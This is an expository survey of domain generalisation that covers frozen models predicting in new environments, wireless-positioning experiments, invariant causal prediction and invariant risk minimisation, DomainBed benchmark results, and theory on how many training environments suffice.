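# Predicting in new environments without retraining: what it asks of a model, its training data and its design

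## What it means to predict in a new environment without retraining

Domain generalisation is the part of machine learning that deals with prediction in settings absent from a model's training data. A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets to fit a collection of examples. Those examples come from particular settings, such as a few hospitals or the streets of one city. Each setting produces data in its own way, and researchers call it an environment, a domain or a scenario. Models usually predict well on new examples from the environments that supplied their training data. Their performance in a new environment is much less certain if they are frozen, meaning that their weights stay fixed after training.

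In wireless positioning, the difference between familiar and new environments can be measured in metres. A phone's signal reaches a base station directly and also by bouncing off walls and vehicles, so the antennas record overlapping echoes. Given enough recordings with known positions, a neural network can learn to infer the phone's position from these echoes. In *RA-LWLM*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a standard network on 20 simulated scenes, each with its own buildings and base-station set-up. The median error was 1.72 m at new positions inside those scenes and 3.55 m in ten new scenes, even though the network also received each station's set-up as an input. A geometric method that needs no training, and calculates position from the angle and delay of the strongest path, had errors of 4.37 m and 4.40 m on the same two tests. The network's advantage over the geometric method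 was therefore about two-thirds smaller in the new scenes.

Accuracy fell more steeply in other tests. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Analogical Learning for Cross-Scenario Generalization*, trained networks on one state of traffic on a simulated road. Under other road conditions, errors rose from less than a metre to several tens of metres. 3GPP's *TR 38.843* (2023), a study by the body that writes mobile-phone standards, collected simulations from many companies. In a cluttered factory hall, learned positioning could keep 90% of errors below 1 m where conventional methods exceeded 15 m, but accuracy deteriorated when the test came from a different deployment. Even a modest change could reduce accuracy. One comparison was between two "drops", which Lin (2023), in *An Overview of the 3GPP Study on Artificial Intelligence*, likens to two factories with the same clutter settings. Another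 kept the hall the same but put the base stations' clocks out of step by up to 50 nanoseconds, about the time light takes to travel 15 m. Models trained on perfectly synchronised stations then made errors 10 to 40 times as large.

Chen and colleagues distinguish two abilities that a single accuracy figure tends to combine. Cross-sample generalisation is accurate prediction on new examples from an environment that was in the training data. Cross-scenario generalisation is accurate prediction in a new environment, where the same input may have a different correct answer. Zero-tuning generalisation is cross-scenario generalisation by a frozen model in an environment absent from its training data.

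### Two draws

The usual formal picture has two levels. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, credit it to work by Baxter from 1997 and 2000. There is a population $Q$ of environments, for instance all the radio cells an operator might build. The first draw yields an environment $e$ from $Q$. The second yields examples from that environment's own distribution $P_e$, where each example is an input $x$ with its correct answer $y$. For a model $f$ and a loss $\ell$ that measures how wrong a prediction is, the error in one environment is

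$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

and the expected error in a new environment is

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\,[R_e(f)].$$

An ordinary test sets aside a random share of the data, perhaps a fifth, and measures the model's error there. Because that share comes from the same environments as the training data, the test measures average error only on new examples from those environments. A larger test set makes this estimate more precise, but it still doesn't estimate the error in new environments.

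A small calculation shows how much this matters. Take a frozen classifier that is wrong on 20% of examples in the average environment, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points from one environment to the next. A tester has 10,000 examples, split evenly over $k$ environments that played no part in training, and wants to estimate the 20%. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{0.01}{k} + \frac{0.15}{10{,}000}$$

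where 0.01 is the variance between environments (0.1 squared) and 0.15 is the average variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome within one. With 100 environments the standard error is 1.1 percentage points. With two environments it is 7.1 points, and it stays at 7.1 if the tester collects a million examples from the same two. Rare failures make the contrast sharper. If the model breaks down in one environment out of ten, a test on two environments has an 81% chance of including no such case, while for 100 environments the chance is about 3 in 100,000.

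All this assumes that the test environments and those the model meets later come from the same population. Testing a model on a hundred cells in European cities gives good evidence of how it will perform in another European city, but rather poor evidence of how it will perform in a mine. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) argues from "no free lunch" theorems that no method can generalise to every conceivable distribution.

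### Two kinds of shift

Environments can differ in which inputs occur. An app that names trees from photographs will receive pictures of different species in Norway than in Portugal, but the right answer for a picture of a birch is "birch" in both. This is input shift, or covariate shift in the literature, in which $P_e(x)$ changes and $P_e(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Environments can also differ in the right answer to the same input. The date 03/04/2026 means 3 April in London and 4 March in New York, and the string contains no information about which is meant. This is answer shift, a change in $P_e(y \mid x)$.

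Under pure input shift, a single function could in principle be right everywhere, but the model was trained on few inputs like the ones it now gets. Under answer shift, no function of $x$ alone can be right in both environments. Chen and colleagues treat positioning as a case of answer shift. They write position as $g_S(H)$, where $H$ is the radio recording and the function $g_S$ depends on the scenario $S$, because the same recording can come from different spots when the surrounding buildings differ.

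They also use this to separate their problem from domain generalisation, in which they assume the mapping from input to answer is fixed. The field uses the term more broadly. Blanchard and colleagues define domain generalisation so that both the inputs and the right answers may change, so readers cannot tell from the name alone which shift a paper addresses.

### Pooled training and the tests that suit it

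The default way to use data from several environments is pooled training, which means mixing the data and minimising the average error. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) defines empirical risk minimisation (ERM) this way.

Pooling has a weakness under answer shift. Suppose the same recording occurs equally often in two cells, at points 40 m apart relative to the base station. If the recording is the network's only input, predicting the midpoint gives the lowest mean squared error, but it is 20 m wrong in both cells. Chen and colleagues report results that fit this pattern. They trained ordinary networks jointly on six simulated cells in San Francisco and Shanghai. Errors were around ten metres in those cells and close to 100 m in three cells in Singapore. These results call for some caution because the networks were baselines in a paper that proposes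 a rival design, analogical learning, which supplies labelled examples along with the query. Pooling did much better in the *RA-LWLM* experiment, where one network covered 20 scenes with a median error of 1.72 m. Information about the station's set-up probably resolved part of the ambiguity there.

Testers have to hold out whole environments to find out what a pooled model does in a new one. The survey *Domain Generalization* (2021) describes the common rule, "leave one domain out", which means training on some environments and testing directly on the rest without adaptation. Testers can choose how new the held-out part is. *OmniLoc* (2026), a study of indoor positioning, leaves out a floor, then a whole building, and finally tests on a separate dataset.

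Even mild versions of the rule lower the measured accuracy. Müller, Zumegen and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial and Temporal Generalization of CSI-based Neural Positioning*, trained and tested networks on real measurements from the same sites. The networks did worse on patches of floor and walking routes kept out of training than on a random split of the data. In an office measured twice, a week apart, networks trained on one week lost much of their accuracy on the other, after ordinary lab work had slightly moved some of the equipment. They still beat a fixed best guess in every case. Information about the test environment can also leak in more subtly, through the choice of settings such as the length of training. Developers choose these settings by checking them against some data, and one of the three procedures in the survey takes that data from the test environment, which means the environment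 is not entirely new to the chosen model.

Testing a model on several held-out environments gives an error for each one. These errors can be summarized by their average, which corresponds to $R(f)$, or by the worst case, $\max_e R_e(f)$, which is stricter. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, point out that an average error of 0.25 can come from a model that is perfect in three-quarters of environments and wrong on every example in the rest. That average might be acceptable to a vendor with hundreds of customers, but not to a hospital in the quarter where the model fails.

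The worst case has its own difficulty, which is that nobody can observe it. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* states its goal as the lowest worst-case error over all possible environments, and then acknowledges that in practice one tests on some unseen environment and reports that. Dwork and colleagues take a middle course and ask for

$$\Pr_{e\sim Q}\,[R_e(f) \le \tau] \ge 1-\gamma.$$

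With $\tau = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, at most one environment in twenty may have an error rate above 30%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training models for a similar target by minimising a high quantile of the error across environments.

### Information is not tuning

Tuning is any change to a model's weights, or to learned parameters added to it, made for a new environment. A model can take in a good deal about a new site without it. The possibilities lie along a line, from least to most change at the site:

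| What the model gets from the new site | What happens to the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The query alone | Nothing | A positioning network moved to the next cell |
| The query and other inputs, without answers | Nothing | All the cells in a new patient's blood sample, still unsorted |
| The query and other inputs with their right answers | Nothing | A local file of radio recordings with known positions |
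| A sample or description of the site | A second network computes a new set | Weights generated for the site |
| Training data | Further training changes them | A model retrained for the site |

The rows of the table count as tuning from the fourth onward. Generated weights are tuning by the definition above, because the weights that make the prediction differ from site to site. They are a borderline case, though, since no training run takes place at the site and the second network is frozen. In the second and third rows, what the frozen model receives is context, which also includes maps and written descriptions.

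Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Wireless Localization*, make the same distinction but call updating weights "adaptation" and supplying context "utilisation". They add that a radio model often has to learn how to use a map or a set of reference examples before it can benefit from them. That training happens once, before deployment, so it does not count as tuning for a new site. *Map as a Prompt* (2026) does tune for each new site. The method gives a positioning network a map of the site and freezes the main body of the network, but trains the output layers on about 100 samples from the site, which changes only 0.4% of the parameters.

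A model that isn't retrained for a new site can still use data from that site. Pan, Guo and colleagues compared three systems in ten simulated scenarios that were new to the models. An ordinary supervised network, working from the query alone, had an error of 3.88 m. A network pretrained on unlabelled recordings from 100 scenarios, also working from the query alone, had an error of 1.47 m. Giving the pretrained network a database of 2,000 labelled local recordings to consult reduced the error to 1.21 m without retraining. The researchers concede that collecting those recordings costs about as much as building a radio map of the site, and that the saving comes from reuse and easy updating rather than from needing less local data.

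Results can be called "zero-shot" despite these differences. In *OmniLoc*, the term means applying a pretrained model to data from a new environment without any adaptation. Pan, Guo and colleagues list zero-shot generalisation among the benefits of supplying external context. Two models with zero-shot results may therefore have received very different amounts of information about the site, so it is worth checking what each received before comparing them.

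### Why keep a model frozen

Retraining at every site is the obvious remedy and sometimes the right one. Lin lists it among the three approaches that 3GPP considered: building one model that generalises, switching between specialised models, or updating the model when conditions change. The objections to updating are mostly practical.

One reason to avoid retraining is the amount of computation it would take in a mobile network with millions of cells whose surroundings keep changing. The survey *Learning-Driven Channel Representation for Wireless Localization* (2026) also describes gathering new data and retraining for each scenario as costly and hard to reconcile with deployment requirements. Retraining causes delay too, because a site has to wait for its data and its training run before the system works. Chen and colleagues give two cases where retraining may be ruled out. A city may require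 driving data to stay with local vehicles, where the developer can't access it. A robot may also carry a chip that can run a model but cannot train one.

Tuning a model for a new environment can also make it worse in the old one. In the simulations that 3GPP collected, companies trained a model for one factory and then tuned it for another with 2.5% to 5% of a full training set. After tuning, errors in the first factory were 3 to almost 6 times what they had been. Light tuning didn't fully solve the problem in the second factory either. Models tuned with 4% to 5% of a full set still had errors there 2 to 9 times those of a model trained from scratch for that factory.

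*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) looked at 20 deployed AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with a language model, and found that 14 used off-the-shelf models without tuning their weights. The teams behind them preferred methods that need less development and maintenance. Speed sometimes favored tuning, and three of the four systems with strict time limits used it. A model must process its context again with each query, which adds computation that tuning avoids. In the design by Chen and colleagues, the computation grows with the square of the number of reference examples.

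Researchers disagree about how far a frozen model can get, and four views recur:

- A model should use only relationships that hold in every environment, and ignore those that happen to work in some.
- Pooled training is enough, provided the training data covers enough different environments.
- The frozen model should read the new environment from context supplied with the query, and adjust its predictions accordingly.
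- A new environment needs new tuning, so the sensible aim is to make tuning quick and cheap.

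## The view that a model should use only relationships that hold everywhere

The argument for using only stable relationships is that a cause can keep its effect when other correlations change. Rain raises a river, and the river moves the needle of a gauge. A model that predicts the river's level from both rainfall and the needle will do well on its training data. If someone replaces the gauge with one that uses different units, the needle's readings will cause errors in the model's predictions, but rain will still raise the river. A model that uses only rainfall needs no tuning after the change.

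*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) gives the general principle. If a model's inputs include all the direct causes of the answer, the distribution of the answer given those causes stays the same whatever happens to the other variables, as long as nothing interferes with the answer itself. The distribution of the answer given all the inputs together may still change a lot.

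Pooled training has no reason to prefer causes, as an example from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, makes clear. Let $X_1$ cause $Y$, and let $Y$ cause $X_2$:

$$X_1 = \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2,\qquad Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2,\qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1.$$

The value of $\sigma^2$ differs between environments, but a regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone has a coefficient of 1 in all of them. With both inputs, the best coefficients are $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$, or 0.09 and 0.91 when $\sigma^2$ is 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 when it is 20. Pooling these two environments puts nearly all the weight on $X_2$, the effect of $Y$. The pooled model predicts accurately as long as new environments resemble the old ones. In an environment where $X_2$ is held at a million, its predictions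 are wrong by more than 900,000, while the rule based on $X_1$ is as accurate as before.

### Invariant causal prediction

In practice nobody has a complete list of the causes. Peters and colleagues look for them by checking which relationships stay the same across environments, a method known as invariant causal prediction. It needs training data sorted by environment, and the faster of their two versions runs as follows:

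1. Choose a subset of the inputs and fit one regression of the answer on that subset, using all the data.
2. Compare the regression's errors across environments. If their mean or variance differs by more than chance would explain, reject the subset.
3. Do this for every possible subset, including the empty one.
4. Keep only the inputs that appear in every subset that survived.

Suppose the environments are three years on the same river, which differ in rainfall and in the gauge fitted. The empty subset, which always predicts the average level, fails because the river is higher in wet years. Any subset that includes the gauge needle fails because the gauges differ. Rainfall alone survives, and so does rainfall together with the day of the week, even though the day has no effect on the river. The last step removes the day of the week by keeping only what appears in both surviving subsets, which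 is rainfall.

The method comes with a guarantee. If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset with probability at most $\alpha$, then the final list $\hat S$ and the true set of causes $S^*$ satisfy

$$\Pr[\hat S \subseteq S^*] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee holds because the true set passes its test with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and whenever it passes, step 4 removes every variable outside it. The guarantee covers false inclusions but not omissions, so an empty list always satisfies it. With data from a single environment, nothing varies between environments, so the empty subset passes and the list should be empty.

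In simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues, this caution led the method to reject most of the inputs as direct causes, including real ones. The number of subsets of inputs also doubles with each extra input and passes a billion at 30. The method also requires inputs that could sensibly be causes, such as rainfall or the activity of a gene, but a single pixel in a photograph doesn't cause anything a user would want to predict.

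### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted to apply the same idea to images, where a network has to construct the stable features itself. The standard example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, a network can do well by detecting grass, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. The difference between 80% and 90% is a clue that grass is not part of what makes something a cow, and that clue is lost when the two sets of pictures are shuffled together.

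Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), divides the model into a part $\Phi$ that turns the input into features and a classifier $w$ that turns features into a prediction. With $R_e$ again standing for the error in environment $e$, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ for the set of training environments, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

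The sum is the total training error, and minimising it alone would be pooled training with equal weight on each environment. The constraint requires $w$ to be the best classifier for these features in each environment separately. If the link between a feature and the answer varies, the best $w$ differs between environments, so the constraint rules the feature out. The error term is needed because features that are always zero would satisfy the constraint but predict nothing.

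Solving this exactly would mean running a separate optimisation for every environment inside the main one. The practical version replaces the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole model, and $w$ is a number, fixed at 1, that multiplies its output. The gradient measures how fast the error in environment $e$ would change if $w$ moved away from 1. When the gradient is zero, making the model slightly more or less confident would not reduce that error. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily a nonzero gradient is penalized, and $\lambda=0$ gives pooled training again.

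The best-known test asks a classifier to tell low handwritten digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9) when each digit is coloured red or green. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label for 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. A classifier that uses only colour is right 85% of the time in training, which beats shape. But no single $w$ suits both training environments, because the odds that colour is right are 4 to 1 in one and 9 to 1 in the other, while the odds for shape are 3 to 1 in both.

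Pooled training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments but only 17.1% in the test environment, well below guessing. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A network that saw only grey images, and so could not use colour, reached 73.5% and 73.0%. Pooling does more damage when the misleading link is stronger. In a similar simulation, *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that accuracy under reversed colours fell towards 14% as the link between colour and label in training rose to 98%, while a shape-only model stayed near 85%.

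### How many environments it takes

Two training environments were enough for the coloured digits. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when so few can be expected to be enough. In their model, each input mixes stable features, whose relation to the label never changes, with $d_e$ environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. They also assume unlimited data from each of $E$ training environments, so any failure comes from the objective rather than from a small sample.

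If the mixture is linear and $E>d_e$, then, barring coincidences, any useful solution that meets IRM's constraint ignores the environmental features. If the mixture is linear but $E\le d_e$, the best solution uses them.

A combination of environmental features can have the same relation to the label in every training environment and still fail in a new one. Suppose the features are greenness of the ground and brightness of the sky, both with noise of variance 1. In one training environment they average 3 and 1 for cows, and −3 and −1 for camels. In the other they average 1 and 3 for cows, and −1 and −3 for camels. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both environments, so it meets the constraint and reduces the training error. In a new environment where cows average −1 on both features, the sum averages −2 for cows, which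 wrongly indicates a camel. A third training environment would normally have exposed the problem, because two features can rarely be combined to give the same averages in three environments.

Coloured digits have essentially one environmental feature and two training environments, so they are on the favourable side of the threshold. Photographs are probably not, because Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more environmental features than training environments. PACS, a widely used set of pictures for such tests, has only four environments in total.

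The non-linear result is worse for IRM. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only stable features for inputs close to those seen in training and all features elsewhere. On the training data, it differs from the ideal model on only a tiny share of examples, which shrinks exponentially as $d_e$ grows, so the penalty barely changes. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like a pooled model on nearly every input, and if the environmental features reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, it is wrong more than nine times in ten. This proves that the objective cannot rule out such a model, but not that training would arrive at one.

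Limited data add a further difficulty. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) points out that a model with enough input variables can often fit every training example using misleading features alone. The training error is then zero in every environment, so the penalty is zero too.

Some of this also applies to methods other than IRM. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) describe each training environment as eliminating the candidate models that do badly there, and the data alone give no reason to prefer one remaining model over another. Advocates of causal methods choose among them by assuming that the mechanism behind the answer stays fixed, which the training data cannot confirm.

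### DomainBed and the strength of pooled training

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, each tested in its own way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test called DomainBed. Both had also been authors of the IRM paper. The first release had seven image datasets:

- two made from handwritten digits, one coloured and one rotated
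- four collections of everyday objects in different styles or from different sources (PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet)
- Terra Incognita, which consists of wildlife photographs from different camera locations

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared nine methods, including IRM and pooled training, holding out each environment in turn. Each method was tested with 20 random combinations of settings, and the whole study was repeated three times, which required training 45,900 networks.

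Much depended on how to choose among the 20 candidates. The main rule set aside a fifth of the data from each training environment and picked the model with the highest accuracy there. A second rule held out whole training environments in turn. For comparison, a third rule looked at data from the test environment, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard as a valid way to run a benchmark. Average accuracies in the held-out environments were:

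| Rule for choosing the model | Pooled, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits | Pooled, all seven | IRM, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Held-out training environments | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

No method beat pooled training by more than one percentage point on average under any of the three rules. Under the main rule, pooled training also beat the best previously published results on four datasets, for example 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and careful choice of settings. They add that rival methods might benefit from the same changes.

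The most revealing column is the coloured digits, where IRM's advantage is almost 12 points if the developer may consult the test environment but disappears under the main rule. This is almost inevitable, because a model that uses colour scores higher on held-out examples from environments where colour predicts the label. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), which proposes a newer invariance method, still uses test-environment data to choose models in experiments of this kind.

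Later comparisons have mostly agreed with DomainBed. *EMGBench* (2024) found IRM comparable to ordinary training on electrical signals from muscles. A table in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists PACS scores of 85.5% for pooled training, 83.5% for IRM and 86.5% for a method from 2025, so the gain over pooling after five years was one point. Papers that propose new methods often report larger improvements. For instance, *Invariance Principle Meets Vicinal Risk Minimization* (2024) reports that its method beats existing ones on DomainBed, though it takes most of the figures for those methods from an earlier paper.

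In the largest recent comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over pooling. The gain was marginal in sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% against 65.6% for pooling, but not in diagnosing motor faults, where the best method scored 78.2% against 69.9%. Networks trained on the target environment itself reached 99.9%, far above both. The best method for motor faults trains on side tasks, such as solving jigsaws made from the different inputs. IRM was not among the methods tested.

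### Whether causes predict better in practice

IRM could perform poorly because it fails to find causes or because causes are poor predictors. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested the second possibility directly by selecting the causes themselves. They took 16 tabular prediction tasks from health, employment, education and other fields, and picked out the inputs that plausibly influence the answer. On all 16 tasks, models that used every available input were more accurate than models restricted to the plausible causes, in both familiar and new environments. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy in moving from familiar to new environments.

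*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the chosen causes did not have a stable relation to the answer in these data, and that some of the other inputs did. On this reading, the study shows that the assumptions of the causal argument failed, but not what happens when they hold. The reply is logically reasonable, but it implies a serious practical problem. If knowledgeable researchers cannot identify the stable inputs in ordinary social data, a developer will struggle to do so for a new product.

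### The shifts that benchmarks contain

Defenders of invariance also argue that the standard benchmarks test something other than invariance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that the environment affects the relation between image and label in only one of their seven datasets, the coloured digits. The others mainly involve input shift. They also doubt that the datasets are realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect labelled cartoons.

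Even with coloured digits, invariance helps only if the held-out environment reverses a link between colour and label that all the training environments share. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tested this by adding an environment to the data. When colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the added environment, ordinary methods still did far worse in the reversed environment than in the others, but most of that gap closed when the added environment was also reversed.

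How often real tasks resemble the coloured digits depends partly on the direction of cause and effect. Bernhard Schölkopf, who studies causality in machine learning, holds that the relation between input and answer is often stable when the input causes the answer and often varies when the answer causes the input. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) argue in *Generalization in anti-causal learning* that most machine learning tasks are of the second kind, because models infer causes from their effects. Radio positioning is one example, since a phone's position and the surrounding buildings together produce the recording. There may be no part of the recording that has a stable relation to position, and advocates of context propose to restore a stable relation by supplying information about the buildings.

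In a dialogue in Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, one speaker disagrees about images. People label pictures by looking at them, so the input causes the answer, and the relationship should be stable wherever annotators follow the same conventions. Pooled training should then do well, as DomainBed found a year later. This reasoning doesn't apply to an X-ray labelled with a biopsy result, because the tumour causes both the shadow on the image and the result. Researchers still disagree about how common each situation is.

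### Average accuracy and worst-case safety

Invariance methods also aim for a low worst-case error, whereas most benchmarks report average error. Rosenfeld and colleagues say they are not trying to minimise the average, which pooled training already does. Discarding unstable inputs removes information that is useful most of the time. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) illustrates this trade-off with models that predict lung cancer. Adding lung volume to smoking and diet slightly improved predictions for a second observational study. But the model without lung volume made better predictions for a randomised trial, because including lung volume had distorted the estimated effect of smoking.

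The coloured-digit results allow a rough estimate of how much average accuracy a model loses by using only relationships that hold everywhere. Suppose a fraction $q$ of new environments have reversed colours and the rest resemble the training environments, with the accuracies that Arjovsky and colleagues measured. Average accuracy is then $87.4-70.3q$ for pooled training and $70.8-3.9q$ for IRM, so pooled training is better on average when fewer than a quarter of new environments are reversed. If one in ten is reversed, pooled training averages about 80% and IRM about 70%, but pooled training still gets roughly five in six images wrong in the reversed environments.

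## The view that enough training environments will do

Ordinary methods had much less trouble with the coloured digits when the data included a second environment with reversed colours. This suggests collecting more environments, which is simpler than searching for causes.

The argument comes from ordinary learning theory. If a model makes almost no mistakes on a few thousand randomly chosen patients at a hospital, it will probably be right about the next patient there, because a less reliable model would have made more mistakes. If the hospitals are also a random sample from a population of hospitals, a model that works in enough of them should work in the next one for the same reason.

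### Counting environments

Suppose a model fails in an environment whenever its error there exceeds some threshold, such as 30%. A model that fails in more than a fraction $g$ of all environments has at most a $(1-g)^n$ chance of passing in all $n$ randomly drawn environments. With $g=0.1$, this limit is 35% for ten environments and just under 5% for 29. So a developer who fixes a model in advance and then sees it pass in 29 random environments can be 95% confident that it fails in no more than a tenth of all environments.

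Training needs more environments than this, because the developer chooses the model after seeing the results. Among many bad candidates, one may pass everywhere by luck. With $N$ candidates, the chance that any bad one passes is at most $N(1-g)^n$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{-\ln(1-g)}.$$

With $\delta=0.05$, which corresponds to 95% confidence, the formula gives:

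| Candidate models | Share of environments where the model may fail | Training environments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 94 |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 160 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 986 |

Multiplying the number of candidates by a thousand raises the number of environments needed by only 66, but making the limit on failures ten times stricter requires about ten times as many environments. The formula doesn't include the number of examples, and it assumes that the developer already knows each candidate's error in each training environment.

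The formula is not very useful for neural networks. A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so by the formula it needs about 210 million environments. This estimate is far too high because the formula treats every setting as a separate candidate, even though many of them behave almost identically.

### The domain shattering dimension

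Ordinary learning theory had the same difficulty with examples and dealt with it through the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension of a class of models is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "answer yes above a certain temperature" can give either answer for a single temperature, but with two temperatures, no rule answers yes to the lower one and no to the higher one. The VC dimension is therefore 1, even though there are infinitely many rules. The number of examples needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, not to the number of models.

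In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork and colleagues apply this idea to whole environments. They fix an error threshold $\tau$ and a margin $\alpha$. A model is good in an environment if its error there is below $\tau-\alpha$, and bad if its error is above $\tau$. A class of models shatters a set of environments if, for every way of splitting the set in two, some model is good in every environment in one part and bad in every environment in the other. The domain shattering dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

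With $\tau$ at 30% and $\alpha$ at 10 percentage points, shattering two hospitals takes four models, for example:

| | Error in hospital A | Error in hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Model 2 | 10% | 40% |
| Model 3 | 40% | 10% |
| Model 4 | 40% | 40% |

If the class contains no model like Model 2, any model with an error below 20% in hospital A has an error of at most 30% in hospital B, so good results in A are evidence about B. The dimension is roughly the number of environments in which success can vary independently.

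Shattering $m$ environments requires at least $2^m$ models, so a class of 1,000 candidates has a dimension of at most nine. The dimension can be much lower when environments are alike. Suppose the input shift is mild, with every input between 0.9 and 1.11 times as common in each environment as in a single reference environment. Any model's error then differs between two environments by a factor of at most 1.23, so a model with an error below 20% in one has an error below 25% in all the others. No two environments can be shattered, so the dimension is at most one. More generally, if the environments fall into a few types and every model performs almost equally well throughout a type, the dimension is no larger than the number of types.

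Dwork and colleagues make one important assumption, which is that some model in the class is good in every environment. It doesn't have to be the best model anywhere. They assume nothing else about how the environments are related. Write $D$ for the domain shattering dimension. With probability at least $1-\delta$, training on $n$ random environments then gives a model that is bad in at most a share

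$$O\!\left(\frac{D\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

of the population, where $O$ hides a constant factor. The proof resembles the calculation by hand. It also multiplies the chance that one bad candidate passes by a number of candidates, but it counts only distinct patterns of good and bad results over the sampled environments. The logarithm of that number is of order $D\log^2 n$, however many models the class contains.

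They also prove that no training method can do much better. In some populations, the share of bad environments must be at least of order $(D+\log(1/\delta))/n$, so the number of training environments has to grow in proportion to $D$. In the population they construct, all the models are correct in almost every environment, so those environments are uninformative. The rest are $D$ rare environments, each of which comes in one of two versions, and no model does well in both. A developer who has never sampled a rare environment can only guess which version it is. The two bounds don't match exactly, since the lower one uses a stricter error threshold and may require adding a few artificial environments to the population.

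### Training for the worst environment

The guarantee does not apply to pooled training. Dwork and colleagues use a min-max rule, which estimates each model's error in every training environment separately and picks the model whose highest error is lowest:

$$\hat h=\arg\min_{h}\ \max_{i\le n}\ \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_i(h).$$

They give a simple case where the two rules disagree. One model has an error of 30% in every environment. Another has no error in half of the environments and an error of 50% in the other half. Pooled training selects the second model because its average error is only 25%, and adding more environments only makes that choice more certain. The min-max rule selects the first model because its worst error is 30%, compared with 50% for the second.

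Pooling is safer when its average error is very low. If a model's average error over the population is 3%, its error can exceed 30% in at most a tenth of environments, because otherwise the average would be higher. If the average is 14%, roughly what pooled training achieved on the PACS pictures, the error could exceed 30% in nearly half of environments.

*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) tested a related rule on real data. Its models can return several labels for one input, and the target was to include the right label for at least 90% of the inputs in every class. In one experiment, the models were trained on satellite photographs from 20 combinations of place and year and tested on 18 others. A model trained on the pooled data, which gave one label per image, met the target in 8% of the new environments. A network trained to meet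 the target in each training environment separately met it in 72% of them, with an average of 1.1 labels per image. The extra labels explain some of that difference. On tumour scans, where each patient was an environment, the rate rose only from 63% to 71%, and both figures had an uncertainty of more than ten percentage points.

### Why the margin matters

Dwork and colleagues show that the domain shattering dimension is at most of order $d\log(1/\alpha)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, and that some classes reach this limit. So any class that can be learned from enough examples can also be learned from enough environments, if it contains a universally good model. This can take far fewer environments than the number of examples ordinary learning would need.

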